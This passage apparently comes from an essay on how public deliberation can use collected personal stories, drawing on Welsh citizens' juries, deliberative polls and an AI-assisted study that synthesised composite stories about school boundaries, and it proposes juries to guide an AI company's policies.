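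A low τ shows that people changed their views, but not that they had good reasons. To study those reasons, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a third event, which had 617 participants. Groups whose members expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it, especially when speakers justified their views. The event had no control group, so this could be persuasion or pressure to conform.

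The measure of justification included examples and anecdotes, so stories may help make discussion persuasive. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study of 65 people in eight groups, in which sharing personal experiences significantly affected opinion change.

### The case against relying on a small group

Confident speakers may sway a group too much, whereas nobody can interrupt a person who is typing a story alone. Organisers of a discussion can reduce this problem by limiting speaking time. On the platform that Goyal and colleagues studied, an automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds per turn, enough for about 110 words or a short micro-narrative. Organisers can also count how much each person says, as *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) did using transcripts, but equal speaking time doesn't give everyone equal influence.

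Critics also worry that discussion smooths over differences. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers in which about as many reported more polarisation as reported less, so discussion doesn't always have this effect. The risk is probably greater when a group has to write a single text, because an assembly may drop a sentence that divided its members, while a deliberative poll can report a split of 55 to 45.

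Like ordinary polls, deliberative polls are limited because participants choose among answers that somebody else wrote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the results as reflective opinions on "a constrained set of options", although most policy problems are open-ended. Stories could help by suggesting options before anyone votes. They could also bring in hundreds of people's experiences, whereas a jury hears mainly from its members and a few witnesses.

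### Who chooses "these" and "those"?

Snowden's rule of creating "more stories like these and fewer stories like those" requires someone to sort the stories. Residents did this in Valley Stories, a project in the Welsh Valleys. Doyle and Smith (2022), in *Citizen Engagement & Democratic Innovation Case Studies*, describe a workshop where more than 35 local people, young and old, read collected stories, split them into "we want to see more like this" and "we want less like that", and then proposed solutions.

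This gave residents a real part in interpreting the stories. But the people at the workshop had no mandate from their neighbours, and Doyle and Smith don't explain what happened when two people put the same story in different piles. Charities and funders later used the data in applications and funding decisions, so the organisations with money still made the final decisions. In their 2021 white paper, Doyle and Smith ask who decides "what change we deem beneficial", but they don't propose a rule.

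In *Dear Dave*, an open letter to Snowden, fellow facilitator Corrigan (2026) suggests asking who can say no and what will happen to the things people produce. Corrigan warns that talk of participation can disguise a process in which someone has already made the important decisions. An AI company that collected 1,000 stories and decided alone which ones it wanted more of would have consulted the public without sharing power, even if every teller had placed their own dots. The same is true of a company that holds an assembly and then ignores it.

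An authority can share power to different degrees. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny, a British charity, distinguishes binding decisions, which are less common, from recommendations with a formal commitment to respond, and from advice alone. It warns that people may lose trust if organisers don't make clear which of these applies. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* recommends that the authority publicly commit to responding to or acting on the recommendations, and report regularly on the ones it accepts.

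A company has some reason not to bind itself to a jury's decision, since it is responsible for its product and the jury could choose something dangerous. But it could bind itself on a narrow question. For example, its safety staff could approve three policies on drug interactions and let a jury choose among them.

### Measuring the Mountain

Measuring the Mountain is the fullest example of story collection followed by deliberation. The Welsh Government funded it to find out how a 2014 law on social care was working. The project collected stories with SenseMaker, then held a citizens' jury, and later repeated both.

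| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 473 | 520, from 421 people |
| People who volunteered for the jury | 42 | 125 |
| Jurors | 14 | 14 |
| Witnesses | 22 | 22 |
| Recommendations | 15 | 16 |

The Co-production Network for Wales' *Measuring the Mountain* reports that the first stories came in during 2018 through community events, paper forms and a website. They were so varied that the organisers gave the jury a very broad question, "What really matters in social care to individuals in Wales?" The jurors spent four days on it in Swansea, and their witnesses included six people who used services or cared for someone (Cooke and Iredale, 2019, *Measuring the Mountain*). They recommended, among other things, that everyone who approaches the system should have a knowledgeable key worker to support them.

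Before the hearings, four of the 14 jurors said they knew very little about the law, and afterwards none said so. Their average rating of social care on seven statements fell from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5. This is weak evidence of the hearings' effects because there were so few jurors and no control group, but the jurors evidently didn't feel obliged to praise the government that paid for them.

The jurors' subject came from the stories, but it is less clear that the stories informed their decisions. Neither jury's published programme includes a session for reading the collected stories. Jurors heard about personal experiences mainly from witnesses, whom they could question, but there were far fewer witnesses than storytellers.

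In the second round, the organisers strongly influenced how the stories reached the jury. *Understanding what matters in social care* (Iredale and Cooke, 2020) explains that three members of the project's steering group coded the stories and arranged the themes under the law's own principles. One of these was co-production, in which professionals design services together with the people who use them. *Doing what really matters in social care in Wales* (Iredale and Cooke, 2020) acknowledges that the steering group then wrote a question about co-production for the jury. The jurors' recommendations also emphasised co-production. They may have favoured it anyway, but the law, the analysis and the question had all pointed them towards it.

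Accounts of how the first jurors were chosen also differ. Doyle and Smith write that organisers drew the jurors by lot from people who had told stories, and that the jurors represented the Welsh population on key characteristics. Cooke and Iredale write that 42 people registered an interest and 21 remained after learning what the jury involved. The organisers automatically took anyone who was the only person in a demographic category and chose the rest at random. Cooke and Iredale concede that the pool was older, better educated and more knowledgeable about social care than a random group would have been. Nine of the 14 jurors had degrees.

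The second jury was more ethnically diverse than the second story collection. Five of its 14 members were not white British, compared with 6% of the storytellers. That share matched the Welsh population's, but it was only about 25 people, and the project had tried to reach more.

### What the Welsh Government did

The second jury finished in September 2020, and its organisers expected a formal response by summer 2021. The Welsh Government (2022) published one in June 2022. Jurors had asked for a Disabled People's Commissioner in 2021, and the government replied that a new taskforce would consider the idea at the end of its work. They had also asked for a group to explore a universal basic income for Wales. The government pointed to a pilot for young people leaving care and said it expected more than 500 to be eligible.

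When jurors asked for consistent assessments of people's needs across Wales, the government replied that the law already provided for them. In many of its other answers, it listed existing programmes, such as a strategy for unpaid carers. Some of this work matched what the jurors wanted, but the response doesn't show how much of it happened because of the jurors.

Smith, in *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land*, observes that when an assembly ends, it is often unclear who in the authority should take its recommendations forward. This was clearer for a UK Parliament assembly on funding adult social care, because two committees had a report to write and could use the results immediately. Betts and Wollaston (2018), who chaired those committees, credit the assembly in *How a Citizens' Assembly helped select committees find social care consensus* with helping the committees agree on a unanimous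 report, though the two chairs had an interest in praising their own innovation.

### Composite stories about school boundaries

Jurors can't read thousands of stories, so organisers might want software to condense them. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, built such a system, StoryBuilder, for an American school district with about 50,000 students. The district was considering changes to its school attendance boundaries, and residents disagreed strongly.

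The researchers started with 2,480 accounts of personal experience from a survey and public meetings. Language models separated events from opinions and sorted the accounts by theme. For each theme, a model combined three to five accounts into one story, told by a single first-person narrator and linked to the original accounts. Human reviewers dropped 66 of the 190 resulting stories, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged, so 124 went online. Processing cost about $250.

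The stories were easy to read and believable, but in a check of 20 machine-written stories, raters judged the links correct only about 55% of the time and often disagreed with each other. This matters because a composite story describes nobody's actual life, so it has no teller who can place a dot to show what it means. One parent objected that the researchers had "created an avatar parent". Visitors used the links in only about 12% of active visits to the website.

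In an experiment, 198 American parents read four stories about redrawing school boundaries. One group read stories made up mostly of experiences, another mostly of opinions, and a third a mixture of the two, while a fourth read lightly edited excerpts from the original comments. On a five-point scale, readers of the experience-heavy stories rated the people in them 3.72 for respect and 3.64 for trust. Readers of the opinion-heavy stories gave ratings of 3.29 and 3.26.

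The groups did not differ significantly in how much their views on boundary changes shifted. With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. The main results include no significant difference between composite stories and the excerpts, so organisers may not need software to write new stories and could instead choose real accounts that describe experiences.

Interviews with 21 people connected to the district help explain why respect didn't lead to agreement. Everyone found something relatable in the events, but some rejected the conclusions. One staff member accepted that the problems in a story were real but argued that they were "not going to be fixed by redrawing". A story can show that a child has a long bus ride, but readers still have to work out whether a new boundary would shorten it and who would travel further as a result.

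Overney and colleagues were not independent of the project, since two of the nine worked for the district and five were its paid consultants. They disclosed this and registered the experiment's hypotheses in advance, which makes its disappointing result on opinion change more credible.

### Stories before, during and after an assembly

Doyle and Smith propose using SenseMaker at almost every stage of a citizens' assembly. Their white paper is marketing for SenseMaker, but some of its ideas are good.

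They suggest collecting stories before an assembly to find out whether the time is right for one and what it should discuss. Britt and Alexander (2019), in *Stories Communities Tell*, similarly propose that organisers study a community's stories about past public decisions and adapt the discussion to them. For example, if residents say officials ignored the last consultation, organisers might publish the authority's commitment before inviting anyone.

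Doyle and Smith would also give members a selection of stories as testimony and let them consult the whole collection. This is their most promising idea, because it would correct the main weakness of the Welsh design. Organisers could avoid cherry-picking by drawing some stories at random and letting members request others.

Another proposal is to collect reactions from the wider public while an assembly is meeting, so that members can adjust their recommendations. This could reveal a practical problem that members had missed. But if members treated the number of reactions as a vote, an organised group could overturn the work of a balanced assembly. It would be safer for members to answer the objections without counting them.

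For the question about heart tablets, an AI company could invite a random sample of people to tell stories about health advice from chatbots. A jury would read a random selection of the stories along with the outliers, question pharmacists and doctors, and choose among policies that the company had agreed to accept. It would publish the vote and the minority's reasons. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny estimates that a citizens' jury costs £25,000 to £30,000, compared with about £100,000 for a full assembly run by a local authority. A large AI company could easily afford several juries and see whether they reached similar conclusions.

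The company could also test whether the stories made any difference. An online deliberative poll already runs many small groups in parallel, so organisers could give every group the expert briefing and a random half of them the stories as well. Neither the Welsh project nor StoryBuilder made this comparison. If the groups with stories noticed more problems or wrote rules that worked better in new situations, the company would have a good reason to collect stories before its next jury.
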